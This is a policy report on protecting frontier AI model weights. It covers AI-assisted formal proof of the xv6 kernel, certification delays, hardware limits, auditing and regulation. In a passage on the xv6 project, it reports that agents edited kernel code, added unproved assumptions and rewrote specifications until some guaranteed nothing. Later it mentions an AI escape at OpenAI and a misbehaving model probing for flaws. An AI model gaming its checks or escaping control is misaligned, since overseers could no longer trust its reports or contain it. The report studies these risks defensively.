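The table compares this effort with the two earlier ones. It assumes that a workday on LOCK was eight hours and that Kaashoek and Zeldovich both worked on all 102 days.

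| System | What the team proved | Lines of code | Person-years of formal work | Lines per person-day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOCK | Design | 115,887 | 21 | 25 |
| seL4 | Code | 8,700 | 20 | 2 |
| xv6 | Machine code | 6,657 | 0.9 | 33 |

By this measure, xv6 took about a sixteenth as much human work per line as seL4. The Claude subscriptions cost less than $3,000, and Kaashoek and Zeldovich also rented several cloud computers. At the same assumed $200,000 per person-year, labor and subscriptions cost about $28 per line.

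The price of the subscriptions probably understates what the computing was worth. *Just Type It in Isabelle!* (2026), which describes agents writing about 2,000 lines of mathematical proof for $140, lists the output of Claude Opus 4.6 at $25 per million tokens (fragments of words). At that price, the 235 million tokens that the xv6 agents wrote would have cost nearly $5,900, not counting the text they read, which was far longer. Even several times that amount would be a small fraction of the $4 million estimated for seL4.

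The work also revealed 11 bugs in xv6, ten of them in the kernel. One could make a processor run leftover instructions from an earlier program when it started a new one. The agents' proofs ran to more than 1.2 million lines but were easy to repair. Kaashoek and Zeldovich updated the kernel 26 times during the project, and each update could shift addresses throughout the machine code and break proofs that contained them. An agent typically repaired the proofs in 35 minutes after two short instructions from a person. The slowest repair took 12 hours, because the kernel had gained a new check and the specification had to change as well. Peter Neumann had warned that a manufacturer would be three or four versions ahead by the time an evaluation finished, but the proofs for a kernel of this size could now keep up with new versions.

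Mathematics offers further evidence that a proof's length is no longer the main obstacle. In November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem about the limits of computation that had been open since the late 1970s. Both proofs came with versions for Lean, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in the blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). But mathematicians had agreed on the statement of that problem decades earlier, while kernel developers have no agreed statement of what "secure" means.

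Results on software also vary more than the xv6 success might suggest. *SeVerus* (2026) gave three agents verification tasks in the programming language Rust and gradually removed the surrounding proofs they could build on. Success fell and cost rose for all three. The agents solved tasks at most of the difficulty levels on one project but did much worse on another, NRKernel, although its tasks were about as long.

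### Choosing what to prove

The xv6 theorem specifies what may appear on the screen when a user types certain commands. It also implies that no program can corrupt the kernel. It does not establish that one program cannot leak data to another. LOCK's team proved that property for its design, and it is the one a lab guarding its weights would want most. Kaashoek and Zeldovich list this gap among the limits of their work. Even if other properties can be proved cheaply, someone would still have to state and prove this one for xv6.

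The agents were poor at this part of the job. While verifying the file system, they wrote specifications that described individual disk blocks, and these specifications became too long and fragile to use. The two researchers had to make the agents describe files and directories instead. In three cases, a workable result took three attempts, each with a clearer statement of the goal. The researchers' instructions to the agents came to about 160,000 words.

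Agents also sometimes made the goal easier without being asked. One agent could not prove a function correct because the function had a bug. The agent did not notice the bug, and it changed the kernel's code and added an unproved assumption to get past the difficulty. Early in the project, agents altered specifications to make proofs simpler, and some of the altered specifications guaranteed nothing. The researchers later put specifications and proofs in separate files and made clear which files the agents could change. They also used a command that lists every assumption behind the final theorem.

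That command does not catch a theorem that states the wrong property. Near the end, Kaashoek and Zeldovich learned that their proof of recovery after a power failure was empty, because it assumed that every restart began with a fresh disk, which left nothing to recover. An agent had recorded the problem in a long design document that neither of them had read in full. They found out only when they asked an agent to confirm that all the projects were finished, and it said that one was not.

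The email guard had the same problem. LOCK's proofs were correct, but they left out the part of the system that moved messages between levels. AI makes this kind of mistake faster to fix, since a team can write a better specification and have agents attempt the proof within hours or days. It may also make the mistake easier to overlook, because people no longer spend years working through each step.

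Reviewers still have much less to read than had to be proved. The final xv6 theorem depends on about 4,600 lines of definitions, plus about 21,000 lines of a standard description of the processor. A few experts could review the 4,600 lines carefully, and unlike the documents that Orange Book evaluators read, those lines define exactly what the theorem guarantees.

Some useful properties are easier to verify than the full correctness of a kernel. In The Cognitive Revolution's *The Great Security Update*, Kathleen Fisher, who led DARPA's HACMS programme, describes a range from simple checks built into programming languages to complete proofs that require highly trained specialists. Byron Cook of Amazon suggests starting with specific rules that a system must never break, such as never writing passwords to a log, always encrypting stored data, and never letting certain data leave a region. A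 lab could write similar rules for its weights, for example that no program outside an enclave ever receives the key that decrypts them.

### The hardware underneath

Every software proof assumes something about the machine. Cook points out that engineers usually assume the processor is correct, and that anyone who proved it correct would then be making assumptions about physics.

For xv6, Kaashoek and Zeldovich used a precise public description of the RISC-V processor design and wrote their own models of memory and devices. The proof work exposed a mistake in the official description that let one processor accidentally restore a program's access to a page of memory after another had removed it. They then compared their models with an emulator, a circuit simulation and a physical chip, and 77 tests found 35 differences. Many were harmless, but in one case the emulated disk could carry out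 requests in a different order from the one the model assumed. They corrected the model and repaired the proofs.

AI accelerators would be harder to model. To prove something about the software on an accelerator, a lab would need an equally exact description of the chip, and the manufacturer is the obvious source. Even a perfect description would not reveal that somebody had altered a particular chip at the factory. The proof would also leave out the radio signals a chip gives off and the time its operations take, unless engineers added them to the model. The shielding and inspections in the SL5 draft would therefore still be necessary.

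### What is small enough to prove today

A leading lab may use billions of lines of software. Proving one billion lines correct at the xv6 project's rate would take about 140,000 person-years. That rate will probably improve, and some of the framework that Kaashoek and Zeldovich built would be reusable for other systems, but proving everything is not a realistic plan for 2028 or 2029. Fisher says AI already helps attackers too, at every skill level, so flaws in the unproved code will become easier to find.

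In a 2026 study, RAND examined whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure that AI runs on, according to Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026), a page on a public discussion site. RAND's design for a secure inference data centre uses formal methods only selectively.

Cryptographic software is the most advanced candidate. It encrypts the weights on disks and in transit, it has an exact mathematical definition, and it changes slowly. Microsoft has rewritten its main cryptographic library, SymCrypt, in Rust. Lean's presentation describes engineers verifying that code in the form programmers wrote it, while it continues to change. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) describes a similar process for other cryptographic code, in which tools translate the Rust into Lean and AI systems supply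 proofs.

The software that sets up an encrypted link between two machines is also small. Galois' *High Voltage* describes a project to verify about 1,200 lines of Linux code that do this for WireGuard, a widely used system. RAND conceived and funded the project, which aims to cut the work from person-years to days or weeks. If it fails, the team is supposed to record exactly where the tools or the AI fell short, which would also help a lab decide what to rely on.

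A small kernel could keep programs apart on the machines that control a data centre, as seL4 did on the helicopter. The lab would still have to show that its arrangement of programs on top of the kernel enforced the rule it cared about.

Three other parts of the SL5 design look small enough, judging by their functions: the device that stores keys and controls their release, the check that a program carries a valid signature before an enclave runs it, and the limiter on data leaving an enclave. The limiter's basic function is to count bits and stop the flow when it reaches a fixed rate. It may be the best place to start, because its protection does not depend on the software behind it.

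Nobody has published a proof for anything close to the amount of code that trains and runs the models. It includes the code on the accelerators, the programs that coordinate thousands of them, and the libraries that researchers build on, all of which may handle decrypted weights. A lab could formally verify the parts around this code and accept that the code itself will contain flaws. That would protect the weights from being copied out quickly, but not from being altered in place.

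## Whether a secured system can keep pace with AI development

Cheaper proofs help little if the system has changed by the time anyone can rely on them. Peter Neumann complained to MacKenzie and Pottinger that vendors were three or four versions ahead by the end of an evaluation, and his complaint still partly applies. A company called Geomys submitted the Go programming language's cryptographic module for US government certification. The module first shipped in Go 1.24, but by the time Geomys' *Go and FIPS 140 May update* (2026) announced the certificate, Go 1.26 was in use, Go 1.27 was on its way, and a newer version of the module was waiting to be certified.

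But the certified module also works in later versions of Go, so programmers can upgrade Go and still have certified cryptography. The VAX kernel, by contrast, would have tied Digital Equipment's customers to an ageing machine. An old certificate does much less harm when it covers only a small part of a system and developers can update the rest.

### How long certification takes now

The Go module's certificate is for FIPS 140-3, the current US standard for cryptographic hardware and software. The SL5 draft requires the encryption devices on links between sites to be certified to the same standard, at the third of its four levels. To get a certificate, a manufacturer freezes its code and pays an accredited laboratory to test the product. The laboratory sends its report to a programme run by NIST and its Canadian counterpart, whose reviewers ask questions and eventually issue the certificate.

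FIPS 140-3 validation took 13 to 15 months for the simplest level, according to *Navigating the FIPS 140-3 Process* (Lawlor, 2025), a testing laboratory's presentation. Testing took only two to four months of that. The programme had about 15 staff and 236 modules to process.

The average government wait had been even longer in May 2024, at 728 days, according to Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP’s FIPS 140 Queue*. The programme responded by offering interim certificates. atsec's *Final call to submit for interim validation* explains that these involved a less rigorous review and lasted two years instead of five. atsec thought the queue had become much shorter by late 2024, but a year later Lawlor said the interim certificates had made little difference to waiting times.

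More recent records show an improvement. Sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* for a security component in Amazon's servers shows that the product spent 377 days on the government's list up to June 2026, 329 of them waiting for a reviewer. Another sec-certs *FIPS 140 MIP entry* shows that an Intel network component spent 250 of 341 days waiting. Sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* for Go shows that the first Go module waited 200 days from May 2025, but its successor waited only about 80 from April 2026.

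By 30 November 2026, NIST's *Modules In Process List* showed 13 modules waiting for a reviewer. Nine had reached that stage since 28 October, and the other four, all SK hynix storage drives, had been there since 2025. The whole list had shrunk to 181 modules, from the 244 that sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP snapshot* (2026) recorded in July. The programme may again have sped up partly by checking less, because it had planned narrower reviews for some of the simpler software.

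A product can still spend months under review after the wait ends. *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP* (Archer, 2026) announced that the company SafeLogic had submitted a module on 19 May and expected a certificate by the end of the year. On 30 November, the reviewers were still dealing with comments on it. Including the laboratory's testing time, a new module now seems to need roughly nine months to a year. Level 3 hardware probably takes longer because the laboratory must also test its physical protection.

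Some buyers don't wait for certification. FedRAMP, the US programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies, lets suppliers use a module before it is certified, or keep using one whose certificate has expired, as long as they record this as a risk. This resembles the waivers that undermined the Orange Book, although a recorded exception is easier to challenge later.

### What can be ready by the end of 2028

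OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028. Thiergart and colleagues also quote Anthropic's chief executive, who thought AI might be only one to two years from building its own next generation. Counting from early 2026, that would be 2027 or early 2028, before the task force's SL5 target if that target slips to 2029.

The table compares past projects with work a lab might need now, and shows when each would finish if it began in January 2027. Where the SL5 draft says only that something takes years, the date is a judgment.

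| Project | Time taken or needed | Finish if begun in January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| VAX security kernel | 9 years, ending in cancellation | 2036, with no product |
| Blacker | 7 years, including 5 of evaluation | 2034 |
| LOCK and its email guard | About 7 years, with no A1 evaluation | 2034 |
| FIPS 140-3 certificate at the May 2024 average wait | 728 days, plus 2 to 4 months of testing | Spring 2029 |
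| FIPS 140-3 certificate now | Roughly 9 to 12 months | Late 2027 |
| Proof of a kernel as small as xv6 | 102 days | April 2027 |
| New generation of Nvidia accelerators | 22 months between the last two launches | November 2028 |
| New security feature in an accelerator | Years, starting before the design is final | Probably after 2028 |
| Shielded SL5 building | Years of planning and construction | Probably after 2028 |
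| Nevo's national programme | 2 to 3 years | 2029 or early 2030 |
| Activating SL5 once everything is in place | 6 months | July 2027 |

Proof and certification took up much of Blacker's seven years, but for a small component they are now among the faster steps. Chips and buildings take longer, and a lab that wants new designs for either by 2028 needs to have started already.

Nvidia launched its Blackwell accelerators in March 2024 and its Rubin generation in January 2026. Even if a new security feature took only as long as the gap between those launches, it would not reach the market until late 2028, and the lab would still have to buy, test and install the chips. It would probably take longer, because a manufacturer starts designing each generation before it launches the previous one. Some protection is arriving sooner. VentureBeat reports that Rubin includes encryption across a whole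 rack.

A lab also can't avoid the problem by settling on today's hardware. According to VentureBeat's comparison, a Rubin rack does 2.5 times as much inference computing as a Blackwell one. A lab that built its secure system around Blackwell would be in much the same position as Digital Equipment was with its VAX kernel.

Buildings are no easier, and a lab that starts constructing a data center this winter has little finished guidance to follow. NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), which examines threats to these sites and gaps in their security, was still an initial public draft in July.

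### Running a finished model and developing the next one

How quickly a secure facility becomes outdated depends on what the lab uses it for. RAND's inference centre has fixed software and limited connectivity, which are tolerable for running a finished model because the same program can answer every question. A new model is mainly a new file of weights. If the approved software already supports the model's internal structure, the operator can load it without changing any code. Otherwise, the operator has to update the software and have it reviewed, but can plan for this.

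Research code changes every day, so RAND's design does not suit the automated research lab that the SL5 draft is mainly meant for.

A researcher studying how a model represents dates would normally type a few lines of code, look at the result and decide what to try next. In a weight enclave, every idea that needs new code would need approval first.

The delay matters more when an AI model does the research. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the model takes five minutes to write an experiment and ten minutes to run it. If approval takes two hours, each experiment takes two and a quarter hours instead of fifteen minutes, or nine times as long. The lab could have many experiments waiting for approval at once, so its total output need not fall that far. But a line of research in which each experiment depends on the last would slow down about ninefold.

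The draft's looser rules outside the enclaves reduce this problem. The lab could test a training method on a small, unprotected model almost as quickly as it does now. Experiments that involve training, fine-tuning or examining the protected model would still be slow, and these probably matter most for improving it.

The lab could also approve and sign one flexible program, then vary its settings. A training program, for example, might accept a different mix of data for each run. But the more the settings control, the less the signature guarantees. If the settings can describe any calculation, the lab has in effect allowed interactive coding again.

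Training across several sites is harder still, because a lab has to carry large transfers between enclaves on disks. In ordinary large-scale training, the machines combine their results after every step. If a step takes 30 seconds, two buildings that exchange disks once a day would combine their results only once every 2,880 steps. In between, their copies of the model would drift apart, and merging them might lose some of what each had learned.

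The draft proposes daily exchanges between sites for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at tasks. Such exchanges are more plausible here than in other kinds of training because each site can spend much of its time generating attempts with a slightly outdated copy of the model. If daily exchanges don't work, the lab must do its largest training runs in one building with enough shielded racks for the whole run, which adds to construction that is already slow.

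A lab might respond by using an SL5 centre only for finished models and training them somewhere less secure. But a thief could copy the weights before they reached the centre, and the training site would also hold many of the lab's ideas. The centre would still be useful against a thief who arrived later.

### Frozen software and attackers with AI

A certificate records what examiners found by a certain date. The software may stay the same after that, but attackers keep looking for flaws, and AI is making their search much faster. Examples from 2026 include OpenAI's Astra model, the break-in at Hugging Face and the bugs that AI agents found in the xv6 kernel.

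A system that can't be changed suffers most when AI speeds up the search for bugs. Ross Anderson imagined a product with a million bugs, of which an attacker finds about ten a year. Suppose AI makes everyone 100 times as productive at finding bugs. If nobody can change the product, the attacker then finds about 1,000 a year.

In the example, the defender's 100 million hours now achieve what 10 billion did before, which is enough to find all but about 45 of the million bugs. If the defender fixes every bug it finds, the attacker has less than a 5 percent chance of finding even one of the remaining 45 in a year. With patching, the same improvement in AI that made the frozen product far weaker has made the product far stronger.

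These numbers generously assume that the bugs are unrelated, that fixes introduce no new ones, and that the defender can spend 10,000 times as many hours as the attacker. The last is unlikely against a state that has made the lab a top priority. But the numbers still show how much a defender loses when it can't install fixes.

Certification can cause that problem, because a patched product is no longer the one the laboratory tested. The FIPS programme has procedures for updating a certified module, and Lawlor advises manufacturers to plan for flaws found during a certificate's five years. But until the update is certified, the user has to choose between certified software with a known flaw and fixed software without a certificate.

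A small, isolated component is much less exposed. The device that limits how fast data can leave an enclave, for example, has few places where a bug could be. Larger components can also change quickly if their proofs are updated at the same pace, as xv6's were. An outside attacker must also find a way to reach a machine before making thousands of attempts on it, perhaps by recruiting an employee or tampering with hardware.

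Isolation does less to protect a research network than an inference centre, because a capable AI attacker may already be inside the network, as the escape at OpenAI showed. A misbehaving model that ran its own experiments there would have many chances to look for flaws. A model in an inference centre would have fewer chances, as long as the fixed software only let it answer questions.

### Continuous assessment

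If the system has to keep changing, examiners could check it continuously. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose this for the leading AI companies. They warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, so they want every finding to state its assumptions and to lapse automatically when an important assumption no longer holds.

Auditors would periodically examine the parts of the company that change slowly, such as management and safety culture. A new model or a serious incident would trigger an extra review. Automated tools would continuously monitor the parts that change fastest, including system configurations. At an SL5 lab, for example, a finding that only signed code runs in an enclave could lapse as soon as somebody changed the program that checks signatures.

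The Anderson panel wanted a mechanism small enough for people to analyse fully. Automated monitoring is less complete because it checks only what someone has configured it to measure. It can detect that a setting has changed from the approved one, but not that the approved setting was unsafe. A capable attacker may also feed it false readings.

Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance, the lowest of which represents the best of current practice. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and neither of the top two is feasible yet. A lab could therefore have continuous assessment by 2028 and still be unable to prove to a sceptical outsider that it had told the truth.

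Continuous assessment also conflicts with isolation, because outside auditors need information from a network that has no outside connections. The lab could let auditors work inside, or send them reports through a slow one-way link. A slow enough link would protect the weights but not something as small as an encryption key, so the lab would have to strictly control what went into the reports.

A small component with a computer-checked proof avoids much of this trade-off, because the lab can rerun the check after every change. The code that trains models has no such proof, so the lab would have to rely on monitoring and occasional deeper reviews for that code.

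## Who could create the demand that was missing

A lab will not pay for years of proofs, shielding and monitoring unless somebody gives it a reason to. The Orange Book relied on government buyers to provide that reason, but they could waive a security requirement when it kept them from buying a newer machine. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a study for RAND, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) looked for stronger ways to make companies comply. They compared seven sets of US security rules, covering nuclear plants, chemical sites, the electricity grid, medical records, payment cards, classified contracts and sensitive defence information. They also drew on FedRAMP, the cloud approval programme, and interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity.

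They could not tell which rules produced the best security because there was too little public data on how well the organisations resisted attack. Their evidence mostly covers whether the organisations followed the rules. That is a serious limitation, since products with Orange Book certificates had also followed the rules and were no harder to break into than others.

### What persuades companies to comply

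Mitch and colleagues found that such a regime needs four things: a body in charge with enough authority, staff and expertise; clear security requirements; a way to check compliance; and rewards or penalties. Companies tended to comply less where one of these was weak.

The electricity industry lacked the authority to enforce its own reliability standards. It introduced voluntary standards after a 1965 power failure in Ontario cut off more than 30 million people in Canada and the north-eastern United States, but some companies did not fully follow them. Congress made the standards enforceable in 2005, two years after the grid's largest blackout.

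The US health department had the authority to enforce HIPAA, the law on medical records, but not enough staff. The law covers more than a million organisations, and at one point the department had 60 investigators, about one for every 17,000 organisations. For years it mostly let organisations assess themselves. When it started auditing a sample, it found that many lacked basic safeguards.

A regulator of AI labs would have only a handful of companies to watch, so it should be easier to staff, but getting the authority may be harder. The 2003 blackout gave Congress a reason to act because everyone noticed it. A state that copies a lab's weights will try to keep the theft secret, so the public may never learn of the disaster that ought to lead to a law.

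### Four options for AI

Mitch and colleagues sketched three regimes for AI labs and a fourth option without one, and rated each.

| Option | Who would run it | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards | A regulator, under a new law | High | High | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | An extension of FedRAMP, through purchasing rules | Medium | Medium | Medium |
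| Industry certification | A consortium that includes the labs | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | The labs themselves | Low | Low | Low |

These are judgments based on how older regimes worked, and nobody has tried any of the first three on AI labs.

Mandatory standards differ most from the Orange Book because a lab could not escape them by declining to sell to the government. Under the Orange Book, Digital Equipment could cancel its VAX kernel and go on selling ordinary computers. In RAND's sketch of mandatory standards, the strictest tier covers models that took more than 10^26 calculations to train. Their developers would have to submit a security plan, report serious incidents within 72 hours, and accept inspections and break-in tests by government teams.

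The fines might be too small to persuade a lab to pay for SL5. They would start at $10 million for the worst violations and could grow by $5 million a day, but RAND suggests capping the total at about 2 percent of annual revenue, or $1 billion for a lab with revenue of $50 billion. In the invented example where paying for SL5 left a lab $3 billion worse off, the lab would do better to pay the fine. The regulator's power to halt training would be a much stronger deterrent.

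The threshold would also need regular revision. At the rate techniques have been improving, within two years a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 calculations while using an eighth as many. That would put the new model in the middle tier, which requires yearly audits but not defenses against states.

Authorisation for federal use is the closest of the four to the Orange Book because it works through purchasing. A lab would need approval before agencies could use its models, and would have to renew it about every two years. The lab would choose its assessor from an accredited list, much as manufacturers choose a laboratory under the Common Criteria. The board that approved labs would include officials from the agencies that use AI models, who might be reluctant to reject a model their colleagues wanted.

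RAND's mandatory standards have the strongest legal powers behind them but target only SL3 and SL4. Only the top tier of the purchasing option, for models that handle Secret and Top Secret data, requires the equivalent of SL5. If Congress passed the mandatory option as RAND outlined it, no lab would have to reach SL5 unless it wanted that classified work.

If a lab failed to meet the standard, an industry consortium could withdraw the lab's certificate and publicise the failure, but could do little else. Its members would also be writing their own rules, and might keep them lenient so that nobody left. RAND cites the payment card industry as a precedent. That industry's standard relies partly on automated scans for known flaws. Independent researchers tested the scanners and found that some missed such flaws. Businesses with serious weaknesses had also received certificates.

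The people writing the consortium's requirements would know how a training cluster works, which would give it one advantage over the Orange Book's evaluators. Self-regulation keeps that advantage but relies on voluntary commitments that the labs have already weakened or made conditional.

### How the Pentagon suspended its own audits

The Pentagon has already tried to improve its suppliers' security through contracts. Its rules on sensitive but unclassified defence information at first let contractors attest to their own compliance. *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management* (Schoemaker, 2024) reports that auditors examined nine contractors in 2019 and found that they were not meeting many of the requirements, including some of the most basic. According to Mitch and colleagues, the problems included poor handling of known flaws and a lack of multifactor authentication, which requires a second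 proof of identity besides a password.

The Pentagon responded with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, or CMMC, under which outside auditors would check contractors before they could win work. Contractors and government agencies objected to the bureaucracy and the outside auditors. A revised plan cut the number of suppliers needing an audit from 221,286 to 78,085.

Schoemaker gives estimated annual costs of about $14,300 for a company that assessed itself and $37,000 for one that needed an outside assessment, excluding the security measures. At the higher rate, auditing 78,085 suppliers would cost them about $2.9 billion a year, while auditing the original number of suppliers would have cost $8.2 billion.

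The Pentagon planned to expand the outside audits from 10 November 2026 but suspended them on 13 July. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026) explains that contracting officers had to remove the new audit requirements from existing and new contracts, and for the time being could ask only for self-assessments. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) called this a surprise reversal after rule-making that dated back to 2019.

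Faegre Drinker's *DoD Suspends CMMC Phase II Third-Party Audit Requirements* (2026) quotes the Pentagon's explanation that CMMC was "structurally incompatible" with its need to add suppliers quickly. The department gave itself 60 days to review the programme. Data Privacy + Security Insider's *CMMC Phase 2 a Pause Not a Pass* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's memorandum also mentioned the burden on small companies and newcomers to defence work.

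The suspension is milder than the waivers that Honeywell's Bonneau remembered, because contractors still have to meet the underlying security requirements. But it leaves the Pentagon relying more on self-assessment, which had already failed in 2019. It also shows that stopping individual officials from granting waivers is not enough, because the department can drop a requirement for everyone at once.

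### What would stop a waiver this time

Putting the requirement in a law would help, because an agency head could not simply suspend it, but even a law may not last. The US rules on securing chemical sites were mandatory, partly because more than 89 million people live or work within two miles of a high-risk site. Congress let the legal authority for the rules expire in 2023, and the government can no longer enforce them.

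Congress also writes waivers into its own laws. The defence authorisation act for 2026 banned the Pentagon from using AI from DeepSeek and other companies in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. But the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* says the defence secretary may make exceptions case by case for research and some national security work.

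Slow approval also creates pressure to bypass it. FedRAMP could not keep up with the number of cloud companies applying, and some federal agencies got around the delay by using unapproved services. An AI agency would face a greater temptation. A buyer who turned down one computer in the 1980s had plenty of others to choose from, but an official who turned down the best AI model on security grounds might find only two or three rivals, perhaps none as capable and none any more secure.

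Taking the decision away from the people who want the product would help. RAND's mandatory option would put a regulator in the Commerce Department, under a five-member board that the President appoints and the Senate confirms. The regulator could publish the names of labs that did not comply. An official who had to sign a public waiver with an expiry date would at least have to defend it.

Cheaper assurance might help even more. Agencies got C2 products under the "C2 by '92" policy largely because most manufacturers could supply them without rebuilding anything. If AI agents can prove a key store or an outbound limiter correct in a few months, officials will have less reason to waive that part of SL5. They will still be tempted to waive the requirements for shielded buildings and isolation from the internet.

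### What the rules require in December 2026

The US government does not yet have a binding standard for securing AI data centres. NIST published draft guidance on the subject, SP 800-239, on 27 July 2026 and took comments until 25 September. The draft acknowledges that established standards for AI data centres are lacking and is meant as groundwork for later guidelines. It covers only the computing environment and leaves buildings, power and cooling, suppliers and staff to a separate project.

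The draft recommends that operators:

- log users' questions and the model's answers, to help detect people who are copying the model through normal use;
- check the identity and permissions of every user, device and program each time, even inside the network;
- use hardware that verifies software before it runs and keeps data encrypted and isolated while a chip is working on it;
- require a person to approve critical actions, such as putting a new model into service.

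Several of these overlap with the SL5 draft. NIST also mentions, in a single sentence, that some high-security centres could limit the rate at which data enters and leaves. It names state-sponsored attackers as a threat but doesn't say how strong an attack a data centre should survive.

The guidance is voluntary for companies, but that could change. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, points out that earlier NIST publications have ended up in purchasing rules. One is SP 800-53, the catalogue the SL5 draft builds on.

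Work on a more specific standard has also begun. The agenda for NIST's July workshop (NIST, 2026) lists a RAND talk entitled "RAND SL3 Standard" and a talk by an official of the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation on a framework for a data centre standard. Mitch and colleagues (2025) compared 126 of RAND's measures for SL2 to SL4 with five existing standards and found no explicit standard for several important measures. The gaps included decoy systems to catch intruders, vetting of investors, and regular attempts by a lab's own testers to steal its weights.

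The strongest American text is U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), part of the defence authorisation act that became law on 18 December 2025. It requires the Pentagon to write security rules for companies that develop or host AI for it. The strictest rules must give protection similar to that of national security systems, the government's own systems for classified and military work. They cover the model weights, source code, training data and methods behind any system the Pentagon acquires.

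This definition excludes models that a lab keeps for its own research, although the SL5 task force expects those to be the most valuable. Congress also told the Pentagon to weigh the benefits of better security against the drawbacks of slowing AI development. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) explained in January that Congress wanted the new rules to build on CMMC where feasible. Six months later, the Pentagon suspended CMMC's expanded audits.

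According to Legis1, another section of the same act directs the NSA to write guidance on protecting AI systems from theft or sabotage by foreign states. Such guidance explains how to protect these systems but gives unwilling labs no reason to do it.

Europe's rules reach further because they do not depend on government purchases. The AI Act requires companies that sell the most capable general-purpose models in the EU to adequately protect the models and their physical infrastructure. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine violators up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to restrict a model's sale.

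Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice from 2025, which asks each company to state which attackers its security should stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. The Act exempts research and development before a model goes on the market, so a lab might argue that the Act does not cover a purely internal model.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, also from 2025, does cover unreleased models. Large developers must publish how they protect those models' weights from theft and tampering by insiders or outsiders, and they must follow what they publish. The state can fine them up to $1 million per violation, but the law sets no minimum level of security. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach and takes effect in January 2027.

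| Text | Who has to follow it | Attackers a lab should withstand |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's draft | Nobody, unless a contract or regulation adopts it | No level set, though it names state-sponsored attackers as a threat |
| Section 1513 | AI suppliers to the Pentagon, once it writes the rules | The most capable, for the most capable models |
| NSA guidance | Nobody | Foreign states |
| EU AI Act and code | Companies that sell the most capable models in the EU | Insiders, non-state outsiders and any others the company expects |
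| California's law | Large AI developers | No level set |
| SL5 draft | Labs that choose to | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations |

The binding texts either let the lab choose which attackers to defend against or apply only to models that the Pentagon buys. Thiergart and colleagues define the SL5 attacker much more precisely, but no law requires a lab to follow their draft.

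A general licensing law also looks unlikely for now. The Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape* reports that an executive order of 2 June 2026 rejected the idea that security requires licensing AI development. Congress could still require security standards without licences, as RAND's mandatory option would.

### What only a government can supply

Labs can also gain from working with the government, which has information and powers that no company can buy. In the June 2026 memorandum, the president directed agencies to help the labs with security, and RAND's study describes what that help could involve.

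The government could vet lab employees in sensitive jobs through security clearances, which would involve full background investigations and continuing checks of criminal, financial and terrorism records. However, only US citizens can get a clearance, and AI labs rely heavily on researchers from other countries. A partial investigation, for example into links with foreign intelligence services, could cover foreign nationals but would need new legal authority.

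In the lightest form of screening, the lab sends in names and gets back a pass or a fail for each. Chemical sites once had to screen people this way against a terrorist watchlist, and the checks identified at least ten people with suspected links to terrorism who had sought access. An innocent person could lose a job over a false match, and an insider who leaks out of greed or carelessness might not appear on any list. The agency that investigates people for clearances also had a large backlog in 2025.

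Intelligence agencies could also help labs with counterintelligence. Suppose a spy agency learns that foreign hackers are sending deceptive emails to lab employees. It could write a short declassified warning that lists the technical signs to look for. A single liaison agency would pass this to every lab, and the labs would search their systems and report back, even if they found nothing. The liaison agency would combine the answers, remove the labs' names and send them to the spy agency. Each lab would learn about attacks on the others without having to disclose its own to competitors.

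Past schemes of this sort have often disappointed companies. One person from industry told Mitch and colleagues that the government sends too many technical details that companies can find on their own, and too few assessments that would help executives decide how much to spend. Knowing that a state had made stealing its weights a top priority would give a lab a better reason to pay for SL5 than any certificate could.

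The most useful help may be testing by professional hackers. Some government teams use classified intelligence to imitate how Russia or China would break in, and they can keep trying for longer than commercial testers, who usually spend two or three months. One government team spent about eight months on a single federal agency. Such teams already work for free for defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure, so extending the service to AI labs would not require a new kind of organisation.

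These tests would avoid much of the trouble evaluators had with documents and the meaning of words, because a team either reaches the weights or does not. A failed attack is weaker evidence than a successful one, as Roger Schell argued in the 1970s. An eight-month test also cannot match the effort of a state that works for years.

Staff are also scarce. The agency that ran the eight-month test lost some of its team to budget cuts in early 2025. Congress has since barred the Pentagon from eliminating certain teams of its own without first certifying the decision, according to Legis1.

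### Small companies, foreign rivals and state control

Complaints about the burden on small companies helped to stop CMMC's audits. Start-ups with fewer than 50 employees told researchers that security rules kept them out of defence work because they had no specialists to handle the paperwork. This is a fair objection to a rule that covers tens of thousands of suppliers, but a much weaker one to a rule for companies that can afford the largest training runs. RAND's tiers are meant to spare other companies that burden. The CMMC episode suggests keeping rules for AI labs separate from general programmes, since a rule that depends on a general programme can fail with it.

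A stronger objection is that SL5 would slow American labs down. A rule covering all of them would keep any one from gaining on the others by skimping on security, but it would not bind Chinese labs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an American lab is six months ahead and that SL5 would slow it by 10 percent. Over two years it would lose about 2.4 months of progress. If its best model were stolen, it would lose the whole six-month lead. SL5 would therefore have to cut the chance of a theft during those two years by 40 percentage points to break even.

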